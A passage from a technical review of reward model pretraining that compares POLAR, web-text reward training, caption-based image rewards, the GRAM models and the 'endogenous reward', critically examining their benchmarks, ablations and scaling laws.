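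The unknown term $c(x,a)$ also matters because it limits how scores can be used. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that a network trained this way learns the ratio only up to a constant factor, so its output can't be used in a formula for a divergence. Dou and colleagues nevertheless write the average score as a distance between policies, which is best not taken literally. Scores for the same prompt and reference are comparable, which is all that reinforcement learning requires in principle, but a score of −5 for one prompt may be better or worse than −5 for another. In four examples from the developers, finished versions of POLAR-7B give scores of 0.690, 0.467, 0.055 and −0.570 to an exact copy of the reference.

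This pretraining rewards the network for detecting whether an answer is correct, but it does not teach the network to prefer correct answers. Suppose the pool has just two models, one of which answers a kind of question correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the reference is correct, the stronger model probably wrote it, and a correct candidate is more likely than a wrong one to come from the same model. The ideal score is then 0.55 higher for a correct candidate than for a wrong one. If the reference is wrong, the ideal score is 1.3 lower for a correct candidate. This is what Dou and colleagues mean by calling the pretraining "criterion-agnostic". The best argument for the method is that a network that detects errors should need few labels to learn that people dislike them.

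The network can also learn to tell models apart by features of their writing that have nothing to do with quality. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text, using 10,000 texts from each model. For many combinations of chat models, the classifiers were right as much as 99% of the time. They distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters from its chat version with 96.8% accuracy. POLAR's task is harder because it has only one reference, but a model's characteristic phrases and formatting would still help a lot. Recognizing these reduces the pretraining loss just as recognizing an error does.

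Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning used a discriminator as a reward in 2016, before POLAR. The discriminator learns to tell an expert's behavior from that of the policy in training, and the policy earns more reward the harder its behavior is to distinguish from the expert's. Dou and colleagues note that such methods mainly handle one task at a time, while POLAR's pretraining is meant to serve any task.

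POLAR's reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so in exchange for its generality, POLAR gives up the ability of a continually trained discriminator to correct itself when the policy finds a weakness. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a discriminator-based reward through the length of its answers. Refitting the discriminator during training suppressed the exploitation. A weakness in a fixed reward model remains exploitable throughout training, so POLAR is as exposed to overoptimization in this respect as a conventional reward model.

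### Fine-tuning on ranked answers

After pretraining, the reward model can compare the language models that wrote different texts, but it has not learned what people want. Dou and colleagues then train it on 150,000 examples, each with a prompt and three answers ranked by a person. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the middle answer above the worst one, using the same loss as in pretraining.

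The three ranked answers take the roles of the three continuations used in pretraining. An answer is now close to the reference if it is nearly as good, whereas a continuation was close if it had the same author. This step raised the 1.8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human rankings from 66.3% to 74.0%.

In the main description of the method, a single policy writes all three answers. This would be a good design, because the policy's habits could give no clue to the ranking. According to the appendix, however, most prompts come from public preference datasets that already contain two answers, and one of four strong models (GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3) adds a third. The remaining prompts are real user queries, for which Dou and colleagues generate all three answers with models from the pool or with those four.

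If the training answers come from different models and the strong models usually win, the reward model can learn the shortcut of favoring answers that resemble the strong models' style. The same four models also write the references for reinforcement learning, so the shortcut would still work there. It would do no harm where the strong models write better answers, but it could lead a policy to copy their style without matching the substance of their answers.

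Paid staff with relevant expertise produced all of the rankings. Dou and colleagues present 150,000 labeled examples as a very small number and contrast it with about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But they describe the version of Skywork-Reward-8B they tested as trained on 80,000 pairs, so POLAR used nearly twice as many labeled examples as that model. POLAR did use far fewer than Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs.

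Developers can repeat this stage with their own standards. InternLM's *POLAR*, the project's code repository, offers pretrained-only versions of both model sizes. Each training example needs a prompt, a reference, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

### Scoring against a reference answer

The finished reward model needs a reference for every prompt, and its score depends on both the reference and the answer being judged. Dou and colleagues illustrate this with a question that language models used to get wrong, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The repository repeats the exercise with a longer reference that spells out the word before giving the answer. The table compares the scores from POLAR-7B, though the candidates in the two columns differ slightly in wording.

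| Candidate answer | Reference: "There are 3" | Reference: spells the word, then answers 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.690 | 0.055 |
| Short and correct | −1.341 | −6.707 |
| Correct, with sound working | −6.476 | −2.006 |
| Correct, but the working counts 2 | −9.289 | −7.105 |
| Wrong, although the working counts 3 | −9.562 | −7.133 |
| Wrong, and the working counts 2 | −10.937 | −8.469 |
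| Short and wrong | −9.523 | −10.820 |

In both columns, every answer without an error scores higher than every answer with one, as Dou and colleagues emphasize. This is impressive in the case of the short wrong answer in the left column, which copies the reference with one digit changed yet scores more than ten points below the exact copy. A measure of shared wording would have rated the two almost the same.

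Which of the two correct answers the model prefers depends on the reference. With the short reference, the short correct answer scores −1.341 and the one with sound working scores −6.476. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 5.1 points corresponds to odds of about 170 to 1 in favor of the short answer, although both answers are right and many people would prefer the one that shows its reasoning. With the longer reference, the worked answer leads by 4.7 points, even though the question and the truth are the same.

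The form of an answer can affect its score about as much as its content does. With the longer reference, the short correct answer scores only 0.43 points higher than an answer that counts three r's and then concludes that there are two. A reward model with such scores would predict that a judge prefers the correct answer just 60% of the time. With the short reference, a correct answer that shows sound working scores 5.1 points lower than the short correct answer, and the short wrong answer scores another 3.0 points lower.

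A policy in training would respond to these differences by learning to leave out its working when the references are short and to include it when they are long. This helps when the references have the form the developer wants, but does harm when a correct reference is terse and the policy needs to reason to get the answer right.

Resemblance to the reference is a bigger problem when a prompt has many good answers. In another example, the prompt asks for one short, witty sentence summarizing Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and the reference is about a royal teen and giant sandworms. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.467. A new, equally witty sentence, which compares the plot to "galactic Game of Thrones with fewer dragons, more worms", scores −6.918. A copy of the reference that replaces the sandworms with dark wizards scores −7.711. The new sentence therefore scores 0.8 points above the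 copy with the factual error, but 7.4 points below the exact copy.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They use one reference per prompt because of the cost, but expect that several would make the scores less variable, especially for open-ended tasks. With five different jokes as references, a sixth good joke would be more likely to resemble one of them. References also add work that conventional reward models don't require, since a person or a model must write one for every training prompt.

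Borrowing references from other prompts might take less work. In the published version of their paper, Dou and colleagues mention early experiments in which the reference came from a different problem with similar reasoning, and say the reward model could still score correct answers higher. They give no figures, but if the finding holds up, it would be good evidence that POLAR compares more than wording.

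### Correctness or resemblance

The examples suggest that POLAR rewards both, and that how much it rewards each depends on the reference. A handful of examples can't confirm this, especially since the developers chose them. Other work helps show what each explanation would predict.

Rewarding answers only for resembling a reference works surprisingly well. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU as the reward, an old machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. Policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained with a reward model, for three base models and on four tests of following instructions. Human and automatic judges agreed on this. BLEU does not measure whether an answer is true, so good results in reinforcement learning do not by themselves show that a reference-based reward model can recognize correct answers. Much of the improvement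 may come from the quality of the references.

POLAR seems to do more than measure similarity. Dou and colleagues compared it with a simple alternative that scores a candidate by its similarity to the reference, using a large OpenAI embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The alternative agreed with human rankings 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the smaller POLAR model. They conclude that POLAR measures the consistency of two policies and not just of two texts. The gap could equally come from the 150,000 rankings, which the embedding model was not trained on.

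In Dou and colleagues' preference tests, the reference is the answer that people ranked highest, and POLAR has to choose the better of two others. The better one probably also resembles the reference more closely, so POLAR could choose it by judging either quality or resemblance. A test with correctness labels would be cleaner. *VerifyBench* (2025) provides one for reward models that use references. It gives the model a question, a correct reference and a single answer, and measures how often the model correctly classifies the answer as right or wrong. Adding correct answers that look nothing like the reference and wrong answers that differ from it by a word could help separate correctness from resemblance.

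Conventional reward models have a milder form of the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, compared with a panel of models, and found weak but statistically significant correlations with the reward in every reward model tested, including the best recent ones. Some models' styles earned higher scores and others lower ones. Conventional reward models pick up this bias by accident from the preference data, whereas POLAR is deliberately pretrained to recognize models' styles and then relies on fine-tuning with 150,000 rankings to put that skill to better use. Applying the same measurement to POLAR before and after fine-tuning would show how well the fine-tuning does this.

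Rewarding resemblance is harmless when a question has one right answer and a preferred format, and may even make the score more reliable. But for advice or fiction, the tasks that most need a reward model, it narrows the range of answers a policy can give without losing reward.

### How the loss falls with size and compute

To see whether POLAR's pretraining improves predictably, Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on at most 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out examples of the pretraining task and fitted a power law to each of two quantities:

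$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible. The fits are close, with $R^2$ values of 0.989 and 0.991.

Both exponents are small. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8%, and doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 3%. Halving the loss would take roughly 630 million times as much compute. The formula for size gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion, so the typical probability that the model gives to the right choice (the geometric mean) rises from 65% to 69%. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for language models, 0.076, but the two are not directly comparable because the losses are for different tasks. A small drop in the loss may reflect a large gain in ability, as it often does in language models.

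The formulas' absolute predictions are doubtful, though the slopes may be right. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The compute formula gives a loss of 0.48 for this run, well above the 0.37 from the size formula, and Dou and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also label their compute axis in "Flop/s-days", a far larger unit, although the values only make sense as single operations.

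POLAR-7B lies far outside the fitted range. It has 7 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fits, was trained on 67 times as many tokens, and used nearly 500 times as much compute. Dou and colleagues plot the training loss of both large models, which declines steadily, but they don't compare it with the formulas' predictions. That comparison would have required no extra training and been the best evidence that the trend continues.

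The trend must eventually flatten, because two models will sometimes write continuations that nobody could tell apart. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, which neither formula includes. Because the losses differ so little between the smallest and largest models, a curve with a floor could fit about as well as a power law without one. The two curves would then diverge at larger scales, where a developer most needs the prediction.

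The formulas predict pretraining loss, which measures how well a reward model tells language models apart before it has learned anything about human preferences. They do not predict its accuracy after fine-tuning or the quality of the policies trained with it. Training POLAR-7B took about 15 times as much compute as training POLAR-1.8B, which should lower the pretraining loss by about 9%. The two models predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one was better for reinforcement learning.

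POLAR's scaling laws show improvement only at the task the model trains on, and this may not carry over to human preferences. WorldPM, for example, kept getting better at predicting StackExchange votes without improving on subjective tests. To test this for POLAR, Dou and colleagues could have fine-tuned all five small models on the same rankings and plotted their accuracy, and the quality of the policies trained with them, against pretraining compute. They expect larger versions to keep improving and want to combine POLAR with reasoning during scoring, but they point out that generating the text for a larger run would be expensive.

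## Training on raw text and on machine-made labels

POLAR's pretraining needs no human labels, but other language models must generate its training text. Several groups have tried signals that are easier to obtain: unedited web pages, unrated answers, and labels that a reward model assigns itself. One group argues that reward training is unnecessary because an ordinary language model already contains a reward. Most of these experiments use so little data that the gains probably come from bringing out abilities the starting model already had.

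### Web text as preference data

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, make preference pairs from web text using a method they call reward-based scaling. They split each text in two and use the beginning as the prompt. The text's own continuation is the better answer, and the continuations of other texts in the same batch are the worse answers.

If a batch contains three short texts, the network scores every beginning with every continuation, which gives a three-by-three grid of scores. The scores for the true continuations are on the diagonal.

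| Beginning | "16 feet" | "no first-order change in travel time" | "n squared" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room is 24 by 48 feet, with a space diagonal of 56 feet. Its height is | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| A small change in the path of a light ray makes | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| The sum of the first n odd numbers is | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Each true continuation is compared with the two others in its row, which makes six comparisons. In the first row, the true continuation scores 1.5 and 0.5 higher than the others, giving Bradley–Terry losses of 0.20 and 0.47. In the third row, "16 feet" scores 0.5 higher than the true continuation. That comparison has the largest loss in the batch, 0.97, so it causes the largest correction. The average loss over all six comparisons is 0.41.

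With $B$ texts in a batch and $s_{ij}$ as the score of continuation $j$ after beginning $i$, the full loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma(s_{ii}-s_{ij}) \;+\; \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[s_{ii}^2+\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}^2\Big]$$

The second part is the centering term, which penalizes scores far from zero. Fan and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01, so the term adds only 0.01 in the example. Adding 10 to all nine scores would leave the first part at 0.41, because it depends only on the gaps between scores, but would raise the centering term to 2.15. The term also discourages very wide gaps, which would imply more confidence than such noisy data justifies.

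Without the centering term, the ideal score is a log ratio, as in POLAR. Here the ratio compares how likely a continuation is after a given beginning with how likely it is in general, so the training rewards relevance and coherence. It never contrasts a good and a bad answer to the same question, because the mismatched continuations are real text that belongs to other beginnings in the batch. The network can still learn something about correctness, since in well-written math pages a right solution follows a problem more often than a wrong one.

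### Gains and ablations

All runs used 11 million tokens of web text about mathematics, cut into pieces of 1,536 tokens. Fan and colleagues chose mathematics to separate clearly the test questions that resemble the training text from those that do not. The main experiments started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and a score head with random values. Before training, this reward model averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2 across five random heads, roughly what guessing would score on a test that mostly offers four answers.

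Training raised accuracy by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on math. Accuracy on safety questions also rose by up to 5.4 points, although the training text was unrelated to safety. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Math | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batches of 32) | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
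| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Lower-quality web text | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centering | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

These peak gains are the largest improvements over the starting checkpoint at any point in training, and different columns can peak at different times. With batches of 8, the peaks in the first three columns would average to roughly 2.6 points over the whole benchmark, but the overall score never gained more than 1.0. The random values of the score head also moved the starting accuracy by several points, so differences of a point or two between versions may mean little.

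Larger batches helped partly because they used more compute. A batch of 32 requires 1,024 scores, and a batch of 8 requires 64. For the same 11 million tokens of text, the network therefore processes about 350 million tokens with batches of 32 and 90 million with batches of 8. Fan and colleagues did not compare batch sizes at equal compute.

The most surprising result is the effect of cutting text in the middle of sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute it to harder comparisons. Their program for cutting between sentences discarded many passages, which left batches of unrelated texts that were easy to tell apart. When cuts could fall anywhere, many pieces in a batch came from the same page, so the network had to distinguish similar texts. This explanation is plausible, but a mid-sentence cut also adds an easy clue, because only the true continuation completes the sentence grammatically. The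 experiment changed the difficulty of the comparisons and added this clue at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

Centering mattered most for choosing among many answers. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy answered grade-school math problems, best-of-N accuracy with the centered reward model rose steadily as N grew, then leveled off. Without centering, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of a random choice. The uncentered model probably gave extremely high scores to a few bad answers, and sampling more answers turned up more of them. A constant added to every score for a prompt could not have caused the drop, because it would not change which answer scores highest.

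Fan and colleagues also used a reward model of this kind, built on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to train two Llama policies. As a control, they trained the same policies with the Qwen model's score head left at its random starting values. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of math problems.

| Reward | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
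| No reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Random score head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| After training on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |

The random head produced 13.1 of the 15.2 points that the smaller policy gained on MATH. Reinforcement learning may mostly have taught that policy to finish its answers in the required form, which almost any consistent reward could encourage. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points, a real but small benefit. Reports of gains from a new reward model should therefore include a random-head control.

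Reward-based scaling has only had a small trial. POLAR-7B's reward pretraining used about 10,000 times as many tokens, even if web text is counted each time the network processed it. Fan and colleagues also did not train their reward models further on preference labels, so they have not shown that web text makes a good first stage. Machine labels, the main alternative, are already cheap. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could write and label ten popular preference datasets, about 850,000 pairs, for roughly $5,700. At that rate, 26 million pairs would cost about $170,000.

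### Captions with one altered fact

In October 2026, some of the same researchers extended the idea to images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They took captions from the web and made a worse version of each, usually by changing one fact. "Two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The reward model learns to score the original higher. The two captions have the same author and style and nearly the same length, so the network can use little besides the changed fact to tell them apart.

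The method trains only a linear head and leaves the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged. In the smallest version, the head has 2,048 parameters. It takes as input the network's internal state several layers below the top, which in one test scored 5.8 points higher than using the last layer. The method uses human preference labels only to choose the layer. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the head scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on one benchmark and about the same on two others.

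The head's few thousand parameters cannot hold much knowledge of images, so nearly all of the ability to judge them must have been in Qwen3-VL already. On the one benchmark where the researchers tried asking Qwen3-VL for verdicts directly, it scored 4.7 points higher than with the head, but the head takes far less compute to run.

The results also cast doubt on the negatives that Fan and colleagues used in reward-based scaling, which are continuations taken from other texts. When the worse captions were similarly taken from other images, the head learned to separate the training pairs with 99% accuracy but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. In another test, the researchers paired human captions with a language model's captions of the same images and treated the human ones as better. That head scored 36%, below chance, because it could use differences in authorship, length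 and style. POLAR's pretraining data contains similar clues, though the model is then fine-tuned on labeled data.

Benchmark scores were a poor guide to what a head had learned. Li, Fan and colleagues split the altered captions in half according to whether another vision model could detect the change. Heads trained on the two halves tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting descriptions of things that were not in the image. They then had automatic checkers label the policy's own captions and retrained the head on those. Choosing captions with the retrained head reduced descriptions of absent things by 5.1 points on a standard measure, but the head scored lower than before on every reward benchmark.

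### Learning from answers that nobody has rated

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use pairs of answers without labels. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two answers and then outputs "A" or "B". Before it learns to judge, it goes through a stage in which it reads only the prompt and learns to write both answers, one after the other. The loss is the ordinary one for language models:

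$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi(y_a\mid x) - \log \pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

The researchers hope that predicting the second answer from the first teaches the network how answers to one prompt differ.

The second stage uses preference labels with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Wang, Gan and colleagues show that the smoothed loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.1 times the gap between the two answers' scores. This loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, so training stops pushing the scores apart there. Label smoothing therefore limits overconfidence, as the centering term does in reward-based scaling.

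GRAM's first training stage used 400,000 answer pairs from a public preference dataset without their labels. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, GRAM scored 85.1 on RewardBench, compared with 74.1 for a conventional reward model trained on the same labels. The unlabeled data accounts for less than half of this difference. Removing only the first stage lowered GRAM's score by 3.9 points, and a generative reward model without the first stage or label smoothing scored 80.0.

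Some of those 3.9 points came from ordinary training in writing answers. When the network learned to write only the first answer of each pair, the gain fell by 1.9 points, so about half of it remained. This matches the benefit of supervised fine-tuning in the Tulu experiments.

The topic of the unlabeled answers also mattered. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained reward models for summaries, first on 100,000 unlabeled pairs from different sources and then using 5,000 labels.

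| First stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General answers, without summaries | 67.4 |
| General answers, with some summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

A gain of 10.9 points from answers to unrelated prompts is good evidence that some of the benefit carries over between tasks. The full GRAM model reached 75.6% with 3,000 labels for summaries, while an ordinary reward model reached 77.8% with 92,000. But GRAM had already been trained on general preference labels, so unlabeled data explains only part of this result. Adding unlabeled pairs generally improved results on RewardBench, with the largest gains from the first 200,000.

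### A reward model that labels its own data

The successor to GRAM also learns to explain its verdicts. In *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers first trained a separate model to write explanations. It learned from 40,500 preference pairs with comments by human annotators. Given a pair and its label, it explains why the label is right. They used it to add explanations to a million labeled pairs from public datasets and trained the reward model on the result. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with new unlabeled data:

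1. The reward model judged 750,000 pairs several times each, and the majority verdict became the label.
2. A filter removed badly formatted verdicts and kept the 500,000 labels in which the reward model had the most confidence.
3. The explanation model wrote four explanations for each label, and a formula picked one of them.
4. The researchers retrained the reward model on the new pairs together with all the earlier ones.

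The formula gives higher scores to specific explanations than to generic ones. It divides an explanation's log probability given the pair and label by its log probability without them, then reverses the sign. For example, an explanation with a log probability of −100 given the pair and label and −200 without them scores −0.5. A stock phrase with log probabilities of −80 and −100 is more likely text but scores lower, at −0.8.

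After self-training, the reward model was trained for one more round on the human-annotated pairs. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for versions built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Reward model | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Conventional, a million labels | 76.0 |
| Generative without explanations, a million labels | 79.2 |
| GRAM-R2 | 85.7 |
| GRAM-R2 without explanations | 80.4 |
| GRAM-R2 without the million labeled pairs | 82.6 |
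| GRAM-R2 with the reward model explaining its own labels | 84.1 |

The explanations account for 5.3 points, more than anything else in the table. The version without the million labeled pairs is the best evidence for self-training. It learned from the human-annotated set and 1.5 million pairs it had labeled itself, and it beat the conventional model by 6.6 points. However, the conventional model had neither the annotators' comments nor the 14-billion-parameter explanation model, so some of the apparent self-improvement comes from transferring knowledge from a larger model to a smaller one.

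GRAM-R2 also did better in reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the answers of a Llama policy with those of a fixed opponent. The policy won 4.6% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the conventional reward model and 15.6% with GRAM-R2. Both GRAM models score an answer by the probability that it beats another answer from the policy, so unlike POLAR, they don't need a good reference for every prompt.

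A reward model that trains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it scores long answers too highly, its labels will be biased toward them, and retraining will strengthen the bias. In the experiments, keeping 500,000 pairs per round worked better than keeping 300,000. It also worked better than keeping 700,000, because the extra pairs had less reliable labels. But filtering by confidence removes only low-confidence mistakes, and a systematic bias tends to produce confident ones.

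The explanation model offers little protection against wrong labels, because it justifies whatever label it receives. A doubtful explanation can still be convincing, as in one example the researchers present as a success. The question asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. One answer gives an imaginary number, and the other gives the mean as undefined in the real numbers. GRAM-R2 prefers the first, in agreement with the benchmark's label, and calls the second "factually wrong". Yet mathematicians normally define the geometric mean only for positive numbers. Checking a sample of the self-made labels against human judgments after each round would show whether such errors are accumulating.

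### A reward inside an ordinary language model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. They call its score the endogenous reward. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain an expert's observed behavior.

They treat writing as a series of choices. At each step the writer has produced the text $s$ and picks the next token $a$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the writer can expect after that choice. A good writer who keeps some variety picks each token with probability

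$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of variety. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the $Q$ that makes the expert's text as probable as possible. A language model does the same thing. It turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with this very formula, and pretraining adjusts them to make the training text probable. The logits are therefore a solution for $Q$.

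The reward for a single token is $Q$ minus the value of the position it leads to. With $V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ as the value of a position and $s'$ as the text after adding the token, this gives

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

Over a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the values in the middle cancel, leaving

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

The endogenous reward ranks answers by their probability under the language model. With $\alpha=1$, an answer twice as probable as another scores 0.69 higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge will prefer it two times out of three.

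The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how good the expert is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the main assumption, that the training text is close to the best possible. That may be reasonable for carefully chosen example answers, but web text contains errors, insults and advertising, and a common misconception can be more probable than the truth. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same proof, interprets the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency, but the derivation doesn't distinguish consistent text from text that is merely common.

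If this reward comes from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2,000 times as likely as the other. Training therefore shifts probability toward answers that were already likely and adds no outside information. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that a second round brings no further gain, and they warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

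They also prove upper limits on how far a policy can fall short of the expert. For the original language model, the limit grows with the square of the answer's length, because one odd token can lead to text unlike anything in training, where further errors are more likely. After reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward, it grows only in proportion to the length. This is a reason to expect improvement on long answers, but a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

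### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. They compared the reward with verdicts from prompting the same model and with the first Skywork reward model.

| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether an answer is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
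| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward needed no reward training and still matched a trained reward model, but it was ahead only on chat, and on code it scored barely above chance. The conventional model that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained on a million labels scored 76.0 on the same benchmark. The Qwen chat model had also been trained on preferences before the test, so its probabilities already reflected people's choices and not just next-token prediction.

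The score in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. Adding up log probabilities penalizes long answers, so the researchers gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight. In an answer of 527 tokens, the average length in the first Skywork dataset, the first 48 tokens have about as much weight as the rest. The reinforcement learning experiment had no floor, and the first 50 tokens had over 90% of the weight, so an error at the end of a long solution would hardly affect the score.

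This weighting undoes part of the derivation, because the values in the middle of an answer no longer cancel. Pretraining does not fix those values, since adding the same number to every logit at one position changes $V$ but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), which finds a similar link between logits and rewards in supervised fine-tuning, explicitly includes this unknown number. The good benchmark results are therefore evidence that the scoring rule is useful, but only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

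Reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's average score on five math benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In one example, the original model switched to writing Python code and never finished, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. The researchers did not compare this with a random reward. Fan and colleagues got most of their improvement on MATH with a random score head, so some of the 5.8-point gain here might also have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

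If Li, Xu and colleagues are right, ordinary pretraining also serves as reward pretraining. A developer could then use POLAR's 3.6 trillion extra tokens to train a better language model, which would improve both the policy and the reward. They also suggest putting existing preference data into supervised fine-tuning and dropping the separate reward model.

The Tulu experiments count against the strong form of this claim, since reward models did much better when supervised fine-tuning came between pretraining and the preference labels. The evidence fits a weaker claim much better, that most of the necessary knowledge is already in the network and needs only a little training to bring out. A linear head on an unchanged network matched GPT-4o, and 11 million tokens of web text improved a reward model's judgments of safety. Supporters of large-scale reward pretraining therefore have to show that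 it adds something a short training stage cannot.

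## How pretrained reward models compare with conventional ones

POLAR trained better policies than conventional reward models did in every reinforcement learning comparison its developers published. But POLAR also had reference answers from stronger models, and it learned from different labels than the conventional models did. In the one set of experiments that separates these advantages, reward pretraining accounts for about a third of the larger POLAR model's improvement to the policy and for none of its accuracy on preference tests. Smaller trials have tested reward models trained on web text, and conventional models usually did better.

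### Preference tests

Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five other reward models. Two were InternLM2 models with 7 and 20 billion parameters, trained on over 2.4 million preference pairs. Two were the first Skywork reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters. The fifth was the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs. It had already been pretrained as a reward model on forum votes, so only the other four are conventional.

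The two Skywork models used about half as many labeled examples as POLAR. The paper's figure of 40 million for Skywork seems to be the size of the raw pool for Skywork-Reward-V2, which was not in the comparison.

The main test used RMB, a public benchmark with several ranked answers to each prompt. POLAR received the top-ranked answer as its reference and had to choose the better of the second- and third-ranked answers. Dou and colleagues tested the other models with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better setting for each.

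POLAR-7B's largest gains were on science and technology (STEM) questions, where it scored 81.0% against 54.8% for the best of the other models, and on creative writing, where it scored 85.5% against 57.9%. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each category, but the percentages fit 84 STEM questions and 76 writing questions. POLAR-7B therefore got 22 more STEM questions and 21 more writing questions right. Chance is unlikely to explain gains this large, but with so few questions the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The reasoning category seems to have only 13 questions, so POLAR's 15-point lead over Skywork-27B there amounts to two questions.

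The overall averages were much closer, at 74.0% for POLAR-1.8B and 72.4% for Skywork-27B. These averages are possible only if more than half of the questions were about harmlessness, where Skywork-27B was slightly ahead. On all the other questions together, POLAR-1.8B led by about six points, 74% to 68%. That lead is a good result for a model with a fifteenth as many parameters, but it is much smaller than the 26-point gain in the paper's summary.

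To find out where POLAR's accuracy came from, Dou and colleagues trained two reward models on POLAR's 150,000 ranked examples without reward pretraining. One was a conventional reward model, and the other used reference answers as POLAR does. The table shows the results at 7 billion parameters.

| Category | Skywork-27B | Conventional, POLAR's labels | With references | With references and pretraining (POLAR-7B) |
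|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 54.8 | 54.8 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Creative writing | 56.6 | 65.8 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| Chat | 72.3 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| Brainstorming | 73.6 | 76.1 | 79.9 | 72.3 |
| Harmlessness | 75.9 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| All questions | 72.4 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 |

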